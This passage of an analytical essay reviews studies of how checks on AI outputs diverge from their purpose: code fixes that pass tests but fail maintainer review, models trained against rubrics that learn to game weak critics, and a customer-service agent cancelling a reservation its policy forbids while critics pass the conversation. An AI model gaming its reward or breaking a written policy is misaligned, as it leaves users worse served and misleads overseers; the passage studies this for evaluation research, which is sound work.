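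*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that regrading can make people careless, and that tired people tend to relax their standards, which would look as if the outputs had changed those standards. Short sessions on separate days would reduce this. Participants may also remember their old grades and repeat them to be consistent, as one person did with EvalGen, so the grades for new outputs should count for more than those for repeated ones.

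A pull that lasts longer than two weeks would look the same as a change of mind. For the supplier summary, the researchers could distinguish them by giving board members the summaries that each set of criteria favours and testing how well they can answer questions about the supplier. When the requester's satisfaction is the only measure of success, as with a poem or a birthday speech, there may be no practical difference between the two.

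## How often outputs pass the checks and miss the purpose

The supplier summary that passed every check and was useless to the board is an invented example. Several studies from 2026 show how often something similar happens with real outputs. They compare results from a test suite or rubric with the judgment of someone who assessed the same outputs in another way.

Two such verdicts can differ because the checker made an error, because the specification left something out, or because the judges simply disagree. Judges disagree when, for example, one board member is satisfied with a count of the supplier's incidents and another wants a paragraph on each.

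Only specification gaps directly support the view that the evaluator must understand the task's purpose. A more accurate critic would avoid checker errors whether or not it understood the purpose, and disagreement among judges doesn't show that the output missed it. Even with a specification gap, a capable critic might have inferred what the criteria left out.

Few studies take both of the steps needed to sort a case properly. First, a careful reader has to apply the written criteria again to rule out checker error. Then at least two people who know the purpose have to judge the output independently to rule out disagreement.

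### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence from people who know the purpose comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its March 2026 study uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix and accepts it if they pass.

METR asked four active maintainers to review 296 fixes that five AI models had written for problems in three of the projects. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project and have to deal with the consequences, so they are close to being the requesters. The four reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

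The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the best score anyone could get from such reviewers and divides the models' results by it, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the automated grader's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers', and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. The 11 points removed by the adjustment are a rough measure of ordinary disagreement over what to accept, since the maintainers also rejected human work that their own projects had accepted.

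For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason, and the reasons differ in how much they have to do with purpose:

- The fix did not solve the reported problem, or had bugs. This sounds like the clearest case of a missed purpose, but the problem report is part of the specification too. If the report described what the fix failed to do, a critic only had to read it. There is a specification gap only if the report left it out.
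- The fix broke other code. Few people who report a problem add that everything else should go on working, because anyone would assume it. A capable critic could assume it too.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Some standards are in a project's written guidelines, some exist only in the maintainers' heads, and some are a matter of taste. In Naur's story, group A rejected working patches for a reason of this kind, because they would have spoiled the compiler's structure.

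The published categories do not separate these possibilities. Maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes, so that figure is closer to an upper limit on specification gaps in this sample than to a count of them.

The reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed review more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also produced more fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many fixes that would once have failed the tests passed them and failed only on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

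Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after the first comments, and better prompting might have prevented many of the rejections. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. The single attempt also limits what the study can show about critics. A maintainer's comments supply the information about the purpose that the tests lack, so the 24 points show only how much a first attempt misses before anyone who knows the purpose has responded to it.

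The reviewers also worked on old problems without the automated checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly from model to model than the grader's, but this is weak evidence because most of the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only models that were the best available at their release.

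### Training a model against a rubric

A test suite that passes some bad fixes does limited harm if people use it only to measure a model. It can do more harm in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers, a critic scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. Any weakness in the critic or the rubric then affects more and more of the outputs.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured checker errors and specification gaps separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, using weighted rubrics like HealthBench's. Some runs used a cheap, error-prone critic, GPT-4o-mini, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

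To find the critics' errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers. At regular points in training, they took the criteria that the critic had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three stronger judges rejected. With the weak critic, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong critic, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

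Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these errors into three types, each making up about a third. In the first, the critic accepts an answer that meets only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required each supplier's name and number of incidents, the critic would pass a summary that gave only the names. In the second, it gives credit for something the answer never states, because the context suggests it. In the third, it accepts an answer merely for being on the right general topic, such as equipment faults. The strong critic made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions.

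They then looked for specification gaps in the medical run with the strong critic. The panel of stronger judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges without the rubric also rated the answers on a seven-point scale. Training had made the answers more complete (+1.07) but less correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91), and had lowered their overall quality (−1.02).

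The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or on what it avoided. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the other kind fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this correlation does not prove the cause.

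All of these judges were models, and no doctor or patient said which answer they preferred. The loss of conciseness could therefore reflect a difference in taste, since some people like long answers. The loss of correctness is harder to explain that way. Nobody who asks a medical question wants more false statements in the reply, so a rubric that rewards such answers has a gap.

This gap only partly supports the view that the evaluator must understand the purpose. It shows that accurate checking against a rubric can favour worse answers. But the judges noticed the problem as soon as they worked without the rubric, although nobody had told them anything about the people asking. Knowing what almost everyone wants was enough, as it was with the vase in the robot's path.

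### How small points outweigh an essential one

A rubric can also mention what matters most and still reward an answer that neglects it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on medical rubrics. The user needed to call 911, but the model said so only after 2,165 characters (roughly 350 words) of other material.

The study trained Qwen3-4B against rubrics whose points the critic added up, then scored its answers on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is based on the detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is based on separate criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that played no part in the training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and direct. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and the answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby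 has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case.

One of the training rubrics shows how this can happen. The user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total, including these:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 |
| Avoids stating a single certain diagnosis | 9 |
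| States that the pain came after a car accident | 8 |
| Describes whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries | 7 |

Suppose two answers differ on only three criteria. The first lists the warning signs but does not mention the accident or whiplash, and gets 10 points. The second leaves out the warning signs but gets 15 points, 8 for mentioning the accident, which the user had just described, and 7 for mentioning whiplash. The second answer therefore scores about 2 percentage points higher, although it could lead someone with internal bleeding to stay at home.

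Before training the model, the researchers confirmed that the rewards worked this way by editing its answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the score changed. Naming one more item from the rubric, without discussing it, raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

Their remedy is to divide the criteria into two to five groups and to award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

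points for a group = (sum of its weights) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. In the car accident rubric, the group on recognising an emergency is worth 59 points. If the warning signs belong to that group, leaving them out costs 59 points instead of 10, or 25% of the total instead of 4%.

The study then trained models with several versions of the reward. These are the average results:

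| Reward used in training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Points added up, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |
| Criteria grouped and rewritten, each group with a condition that voids it | 36.8 |

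Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third. Asking the critic to read the whole list and give one overall score recovered slightly more. Giving the critical criteria heavier weights did not help, which suggests that requesters can't rely on weights alone to express their priorities.

Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar reversal on criteria that were missing from the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that the way a rubric combines its criteria matters too. Both problems are specification gaps, because an answer can score well on everything written down and still fail the user. But a problem with how criteria are combined is easier to repair. The warning signs were already in the rubric, and somebody who understood the case only had to record that an answer without them is unacceptable. Grouping left two-thirds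 of the loss in place, and that remainder may have more to do with missing criteria, or with the points of different groups still being added together.

The same rubrics didn't cause this damage when they were used only to choose between finished answers. A model trained to imitate the highest-scoring of six answers reached an appropriateness score of 66.3, well above the untrained model. So a rubric that is good enough for picking the best of a few answers may not be good enough to train against directly.

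The scores again came from a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). In the same study, two models compared answers from before and after training without seeing a rubric, and they disagreed sharply. In science, excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra length.

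Neither judge knew who was asking, so some of this apparent disagreement may really be a lack of information about the purpose.

Training against a rubric does not always lead away from what people want. In creative and practical writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and its appropriateness score rose by 16 points. The researchers could not explain why writing was different.

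### Agents that break a rule politely

Agents can change records as well as write text, so a conversation may read well and still end in a harmful action. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps airline and retail customers under a written company policy. In one, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that cannot be cancelled under the policy. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and a critic reads the transcript and passes the conversation.

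Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any critic's verdict, then settled their differences. They found that the agent had handled the request incorrectly in about 43% of conversations. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations, which is roughly nine out of ten failures, and wrongly failed 1.8%. These figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

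The critic's instructions did not include the policy, so it had no basis for flagging the cancellation as forbidden. But the company had written the rule down, so this was not a specification gap. When Im added the full policy to the critic's instructions, the share of conversations it wrongly passed fell only from 39.9% to 37.8%. Most of the remaining wrong passes were due to checker error.

The annotators found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that it should not have made, and 55 in which it had done everything right. With complete transcripts, the critics dealt with them as follows:

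| Critic | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The policy made no real difference to the weaker model, but it made the stronger one reject most of the good work. Some of those 40 rejections may be disagreements rather than errors, since the annotators had decided to excuse missteps that the agent corrected before the end, and a strict reader of the policy might not excuse them.

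The simple rule in the last row uses no model. It compares whether the agent changed a record with whether the task called for a change. It did much better than the models on these cases, but only because somebody had already noted whether each task called for a change. That note states a small part of the task's purpose, so the result favours the view that requesters can write purposes down for critics. The rule does not check whether a change was the right one. It caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing a record. Most of the others involved a change that was due but had the wrong content or came at the wrong time.

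The two annotators at first agreed only 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied with the policy, and 74% after meeting to clarify the criterion. Calling every conversation compliant would have matched their final labels 69% of the time, more often than any critic in the main comparison did. The study therefore cannot show which critics judge compliance well. It also covers only 11 forbidden changes, and its agents ran on two older models.

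Im also tried a critic that reviewed each change before the agent made it, and found no significant drop in forbidden changes. In one case, this critic rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation that the order was still pending. The confirmation was at character 950 of a message, but the software had passed on only the first 800 characters, so a more capable critic would have had the same problem.

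### What stronger checkers and better rubrics repaired

In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the weak critic with the strong one removed most checker errors and also reduced the damage from the rubrics' gaps. The loss in overall quality, as rated by judges without the rubric, fell by more than half in both medicine and science. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak critic began to get worse after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the model trained with the strong critic kept improving to the end. But judges without the rubric still preferred the original model to every trained one, most narrowly in science, where the trained model won 37.6% of the time.

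A strong critic is expensive to run on every answer, so *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a weak one harder to exploit by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the score at each training step. Suppose a model has learned to open every answer with a tidy list of bullet points because the critic always marks such answers as "well-organized". Since that criterion is now sometimes missing, the habit no longer raises the score every time.

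Sometimes several criteria require nearly the same thing, and a variant of the method removes such criteria together. If three near-copies each have a 50% chance of removal, the method removes all three 12.5% of the time if it removes them independently, but 50% of the time if it removes them as a group.

Yang and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the critic and measured the results with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For their largest model, removing about half the criteria raised the average score the judge gave late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 on questions about research and from 28.2 to 30.1 on difficult medical questions. On the questions about research, the share of criteria that the critic passed but the judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%.

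Even so, the score on the research questions had peaked at 69.8 earlier in the same run, so the method slowed the decline but did not stop it. It also works mainly on checker errors, because randomly selecting criteria from a rubric cannot add a missing one, such as a criterion about the supplier.

A direct fix is to add the missing criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one general criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to respond to what the user had asked, stay within that scope and suit the person asking. When the critic added up the points, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, about the same gain as from grouping some 30 criteria. When the new criterion was combined with the grouped and rewritten criteria, appropriateness reached 43.1, more than half of the way back to the untrained model's 54.1.

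The researchers do not count this as part of their method, because the new criterion is nearly the same as the clinicians' criteria used to measure the result. The critic also applied it badly. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged about half of a sample of those verdicts unjustified.

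## How well a written purpose guides another judge

A requester who writes down a purpose usually wants someone else to apply it. The manager might give the same sentence about the board to a deputy, a hired rater and a critic, hoping that all three will judge the supplier summary as the manager would. Researchers can test whether a reader does this by giving the writer and the reader the same case and comparing their decisions. The most informative cases are ones the writer did not foresee, because a reader can get the others right by following instructions without understanding their purpose.

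### Officers and their commander's intent

Armies faced this problem long before anyone judged AI outputs. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, group armies with air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where a distant supervisor also gives plans to people on the spot. These plans often do not fit what happens, so those people have to adapt them to what they think the supervisor wants.

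The US Army has its commanders add a statement of intent to their orders. According to its 1993 field manual, this should be a concise statement of the operation's purpose that guides subordinates "even when the plan and concept no longer apply". An evaluator needs similar guidance from a written purpose when an output takes an unexpected form.

Even people who regularly write statements of purpose find it hard to write them well. Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer, quotes one by a brigade commander in "Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence" (Military Review, 2000). Most of the statement tells each unit where to go and what to destroy, so a unit that could not do these things would learn little about what to do instead. When a battalion commander later asked for his unit's mission, the brigade commander named one task and explained that another force could not get through unless the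 battalion did it properly. Shattuck considers this reply arguably clearer than the written statement. A requester who fills a rubric with headings and word limits makes a similar mistake.

Shattuck tested how well intent statements work in four battalions:

1. Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent.
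2. The four company commanders in each battalion spent another week writing orders for their companies, which they then explained to the battalion commander.
3. An investigator wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next.
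4. The battalion commander said how each company commander ought to respond, and the company commanders said what they would do. The battalion commander then compared the answers.

The 16 company commanders received two reports each and made 32 decisions in total. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53%, matched their intent.

Shattuck also gives a stricter count, which excludes six of the 17 cases counted as matches. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". By this count, 11 of the 32 decisions matched, or 34%.

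The strict count requires both the right decision and the right reasoning. Someone who cared only about the decision would count the three coincidences but not the three near misses, which gives 14 of 32, or 44%. Someone who cared only about whether the officers understood the intent might do the opposite and also get 44%. In judging AI outputs, the coincidences are the bigger worry, because comparing verdicts doesn't reveal them. A critic that rejects the supplier summary because it miscounted the words agrees with the manager this time, but will probably pass the next summary that leaves out the supplier.

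### Why the officers decided differently

The company commanders whose decisions matched began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those whose decisions did not match generally did not refer to the statement at all. They also made other mistakes:

- One wanted to move his company when there was no time, so the enemy would have attacked its flank on the way.
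- A few would not act until they had more information.
- Some had information about enemy units but did not take it into account.
- Some kept to their assigned mission although an unexpected event nearby endangered the larger goal.
- Some understood a technical term, such as "delay", differently from their battalion commander.

Better wording would have helped with the last of these mistakes, and perhaps with the one before it, but it would not have shown an officer how long a company takes to move. In Zave and Jackson's terms, that officer could have had the requirement R and still failed for lack of domain knowledge K. Similarly, a written purpose for the supplier summary would not show a critic how much of the equipment comes from the supplier.

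The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that the longer-serving ones did better. This is slight evidence against Naur's view that people come to understand the purpose by working with those who already understand it. But 16 officers are too few to reveal a modest effect, and people can work together for months without discussing what to do when a plan fails.

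The 53% is also imprecise. If the 32 decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, and it is probably larger because officers in the same battalion shared a commander and an intent statement. The study had no group of officers who received orders without a statement of intent, so it cannot show how much the statements helped. Matching the commander half the time takes some understanding, because an officer can respond to a surprise in many ways. The same score would be weaker evidence of understanding in a critic that passes or fails outputs, since it could match the requester half the time by tossing a coin.

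The officers had many advantages over a hired rater, though. They shared a profession with the author, spent a week working with the text, and explained their plans to the author before anything went wrong.

### Rubrics written by people and by models

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test with AI judges. Each judge saw a request and two answers and had to choose the answer that people had preferred. The 1,147 pairs came from existing datasets and were chosen to be difficult. In many of them, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had neater formatting, or sounded more confident.

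Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each request, and a senior reviewer combined the two, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most rubrics had four to six yes-or-no questions. The annotators saw the request but not the answers, and included requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

The researchers tested each judge without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. These are the results for six of the seven judges, as the percentage of pairs they got right:

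| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | No rubric | Gain from own to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 40.2 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 38.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 24.9 |

Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 27 percentage points between model-written and human rubrics. Most of the judges gained only two or three points from writing their own rubric. The small gain makes sense because writing a rubric organises what a judge already knows but adds no new information.

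Generating more criteria did not help either. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a complete rubric of its own.

The researchers compared the models' rubrics with the human ones to find out what the models had missed. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the human criteria, and the best method started from general criteria that people had selected. Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but some may have been reasonable points that one annotator had made and the reviewer had removed.

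In one example, a user asks for a program that converts every query in the database language SQL to MongoDB's query language. No short program can do this. The human rubric requires the answer to state this limit and list which queries it covers. The model's rubric requires particular software libraries and complete coverage, so it favours an answer that falsely claims to cover every query over one that covers only some and states its limits.

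The differences were largest for safety. Judges chose the right answer in 25% to 39% of the safety pairs when they used their own rubrics, and in 89% to 95% when they used human rubrics, which stated when an answer should be a refusal.

The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary requests. The researchers looked for pairs in which appearances mislead, and kept some because AI judges had reasoned badly about them. Developers have since released stronger models, but the gap varied little between GPT-4o mini and much more capable models, so a somewhat better model would probably not have closed it.

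### What the rubric writers knew

The annotators were better than the models at working out what a given kind of request normally requires and at deciding which requirements matter. Their advantage cannot have come from knowing what a particular requester wanted. The requests came from existing datasets, so the annotators almost certainly had not made them, and they saw the same words as the models and had nobody to ask.

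This is good evidence that requesters can write down a task's purpose for critics to use. A handful of short questions raised several judges' accuracy from little better than chance to about 85%. The people who wrote the questions had to understand the request well, but they didn't have to read the answers. A rubric that works for choosing between two finished answers may still do damage when developers train a model to score well on it.

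The results are less favourable to the idea of having critics infer the purpose. All the judges could read the request about the elderly walkers, but the models' rubrics missed about half or more of the criteria that people found in requests like it. People found these criteria without further information, so the task is possible, and a future model might do it as well. The idea also includes letting critics ask questions, which these judges had no opportunity to do.

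Rubrics written without seeing the answers worked well, which is some evidence against the view that criteria become clear only during judging. The test was not completely blind, however, because the researchers checked some of the safety and reasoning rubrics against other model answers to make sure the rubrics separated good answers from bad. An accuracy of 85% also leaves room for criteria that the annotators would have added after reading the pairs.

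The study provides the least evidence on whether an evaluator must know the purpose of a specific task, because nobody involved knew it. One request reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing interest rate rather than guess it, while the model's rubric rewards an answer that assumes 3% and calculates correctly. Asking is sensible, because a single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% a year but to about 689,000 at 6%. But someone who only wanted a rough idea might prefer an estimate with its assumption stated. The annotators, who had not made the request, chose the more cautious reading, and the people whose preferences served as the correct answers had probably not made it either.

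A high score therefore means that the rubric helped a model agree with one group of outsiders. For the supplier summary, two careful annotators who had only the manager's request would have no more reason than the hired rater to mention the supplier, so their rubric would reliably lead a critic to the wrong verdict.

### Judges that misapply a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, the better judges chose the wrong answer in about 15% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguity in the preferences and partly to the judges, which sometimes identified that an answer failed a criterion and then ignored the failure. In one pair, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of game software. The judge noted that one answer did not provide this, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

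Another rubric required a screenplay that named a real professional quarterback. Neither answer did both, so the judge counted how many of the five criteria each satisfied and chose the answer with four. Counting treats all five as equally important, although the people who wrote the rubric considered the screenplay format and the real quarterback essential. The judge knew the criteria but not their relative importance, much as the officers knew their missions but sometimes forgot which goal the missions served.

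In a third pair, both answers gave advice about drinking water and met every criterion, so the judge invented another criterion to choose between them. This was not a checker error, because the rubric gave no basis for choosing. A sentence about who needed the advice might have given the judge one.

Models also match the strictness of their criteria to what matters less well than people do. Zhang and colleagues rated 574 human criteria and 732 model-written ones for how strict they were and how necessary they were to the request. The correlation between strictness and necessity was 0.306 for the human criteria and 0.133 for the model-written ones, so people were somewhat more likely to be strict about things that mattered.

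### Rubrics borrowed from similar tasks

A model that writes poor rubrics from the request alone may do better after seeing rubrics that people wrote for similar requests. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested this with HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. A small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote new rubrics for 300 of the benchmark's medical conversations. A judge then scored physicians' answers twice, once with the model's rubric and once with the physicians' rubric.

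When the model saw only the conversation, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.426, where 1 would mean both rubrics put the answers in the same order. Adding 20 random examples of other conversations with their rubrics raised it to 0.466, and adding the 20 most similar examples raised it to 0.545. Random examples can teach the format and the usual level of detail, so the further improvement with similar examples suggests the model also learned something about the kind of case. The share of the physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, although the model also repeated itself more.

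One conversation shows what the model gained. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards telling her to arrange urgent transport with the staff and explaining how to position herself if the umbilical cord comes out first. It deducts 10 points for recommending manoeuvres she could never perform on herself. The rubric the model wrote without examples calls for a transfer and a list of warning signs, but includes little about what she can do while she waits.

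That rubric also has a more basic fault. In HealthBench, negative points are for things an answer should not do, but the model gave −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". All five of its negative criteria describe good behaviour in this way. Read literally, an answer that met every criterion would receive

(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3) − (5 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2) = 17 − 17 = 0 points

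The rubric the model wrote with similar examples has this mistake in only one of its five negative criteria, so a perfect answer would get 47 of the rubric's 57 points, or 82%. Such reversals may help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 on the rubrics written without examples but 0.366 on the physicians' own rubrics.

A larger model would probably confuse the signs less often. Still, the benefit of similar examples fits the narrower version of Naur's argument, that a learner needs examples as well as rules. For the supplier summary, the examples might be last quarter's summaries with the manager's corrections. They would help a critic if the board's questions changed little between quarters, but could mislead it if the supplier was a new concern for the board.

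Dhole also compared human-written rubrics with different levels of detail. Criteria specific to each conversation helped AI judges pick the better answer more often than criteria shared across many conversations, and both worked better than no rubric. With the most general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, judges often passed both the good and the bad answer, so a requester who writes "make it useful" gives a judge little to apply.

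### When a rubric is worse than none

A bad rubric can make judgments worse because a judge that follows it stops relying on its own sense of what is good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports an experiment on JudgeBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with simple rubrics written by a model.

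This seems to conflict with *RubricBench*, where judges did better with their own rubrics than with none. One possible explanation is that its pairs included many bad answers that were long and well formatted, so almost any list of criteria would draw a judge's attention away from appearances. A poor list may only distract a judge that was not already being misled. The two tests also used different models and different ways of writing rubrics.

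The survey cites a still larger contrast for legal work. When evaluators compared answers in pairs, the resulting order had a correlation of 0.908 with the known order of quality, compared with only 0.150 when they scored the answers with rubrics. People who know a field can apparently recognise better work without being able to list what makes it better. That supports Naur, although this is one result from one field, and badly written rubrics could also explain it.

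Chen and colleagues also describe a theorem that, for any finite list of criteria, there is some goal with which the total score has no correlation. Suppose the rubric for the supplier summary covers only accuracy, length and the number of incidents included. Take several summaries with different scores, and make two versions of each that differ only in whether they name the supplier. The rubric gives both versions the same score. If the board cares only about whether the supplier is named, half the summaries at every score are useful, so the score doesn't predict whether a summary is useful.

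This is a strong objection to using one rubric for every task, but a much weaker one to a rubric written for a particular task, because its author can add the criterion that the task's goal requires. The theorem guarantees that the rubric misses some goal, but the requester may not have that goal.

Few researchers test a rubric against the outcome the requester gets. One study that the survey describes did this by comparing rubric scores with how often customers bought something. Some criteria were strongly related to purchases and others hardly at all, and including the irrelevant ones made the total score less informative. Measuring agreement between judges would not have revealed the problem, because judges can agree perfectly about something that has no effect on sales.

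### Rewriting the disputed clauses

Judges often disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, and one response is to rewrite the disputed criteria until the judges agree. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether this also brings AI judges closer to people's judgments. They used five judges from three companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and the rewriting procedure used no human ratings.

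They first split each rubric into single criteria and had the judges apply these to a sample of outputs. Five judges form ten pairs, so if three judges pass an output on a criterion and two fail it, six pairs disagree (3 × 2), while a four-to-one split makes four pairs disagree. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria with the most disagreement, up to half of each rubric's criteria and never more than five. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of criteria chosen at random from the rest.

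Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For agreement with people, they used a different measure for each dataset. Rewriting the disputed criteria had these effects:

| Outputs | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
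|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Dialogue | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the increase for news summaries met the standard the researchers had set beforehand. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, so disagreement fell from about 42% to 35% of the level expected by chance. Rewriting the randomly chosen criteria left alpha at 0.572, so it mattered which criteria the editor rewrote. But the judges' ratings came no closer to the experts' ratings of the summaries.

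Han and Kim suggest a plausible reason. Disagreement shows that a criterion can be read in more than one way, but not which reading its author intended. For example, five critics might disagree about whether the supplier "had a part in" the 4 incidents in which operators misused its machines. An editor could end the disagreement by changing the wording to "incidents that a fault in the supplier's equipment caused". All five critics would then count 5 incidents, which would be wrong if the board wanted all 9.

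On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the disputed criteria than after it rewrote the random ones. None of these differences was statistically clear, so they are at most a hint that forcing a consensus can reduce agreement with people. One possible reason is that judges' mistakes partly cancel out in the average when they read a criterion in different ways, but not when they all adopt the same wrong reading.

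The results for the other two datasets are harder to interpret. In the medical rubrics, the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the cases, so even a large effect on those would have been difficult to see. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, and the other two judges were small models. Han and Kim also point out that failing to detect a change does not prove there was none.

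They recommend using disagreement among judges to find ambiguous criteria, and human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. TiCoder divides the work similarly when it shows a developer an input on which its candidate programs disagree.

Shattuck's remedy for the army could serve the same purpose. He proposes that a third officer write three to five reports of unexpected events. The commander and the subordinates separately record videos saying what each subordinate should do and why, then watch them together. The third officer looks for differences in their reasoning as well as their decisions. A manager could do this with a deputy or a critic in less than an hour, using a few hard-to-judge summaries, such as one that names the supplier but runs to 540 words, or one that counts only 5 of the 9 incidents. Both might reject the second summary, the manager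 because the board wants all 9 incidents and the critic because it had misread a report. Comparing their reasons would show that they had agreed by coincidence.

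## What critics do to an evaluator's own understanding

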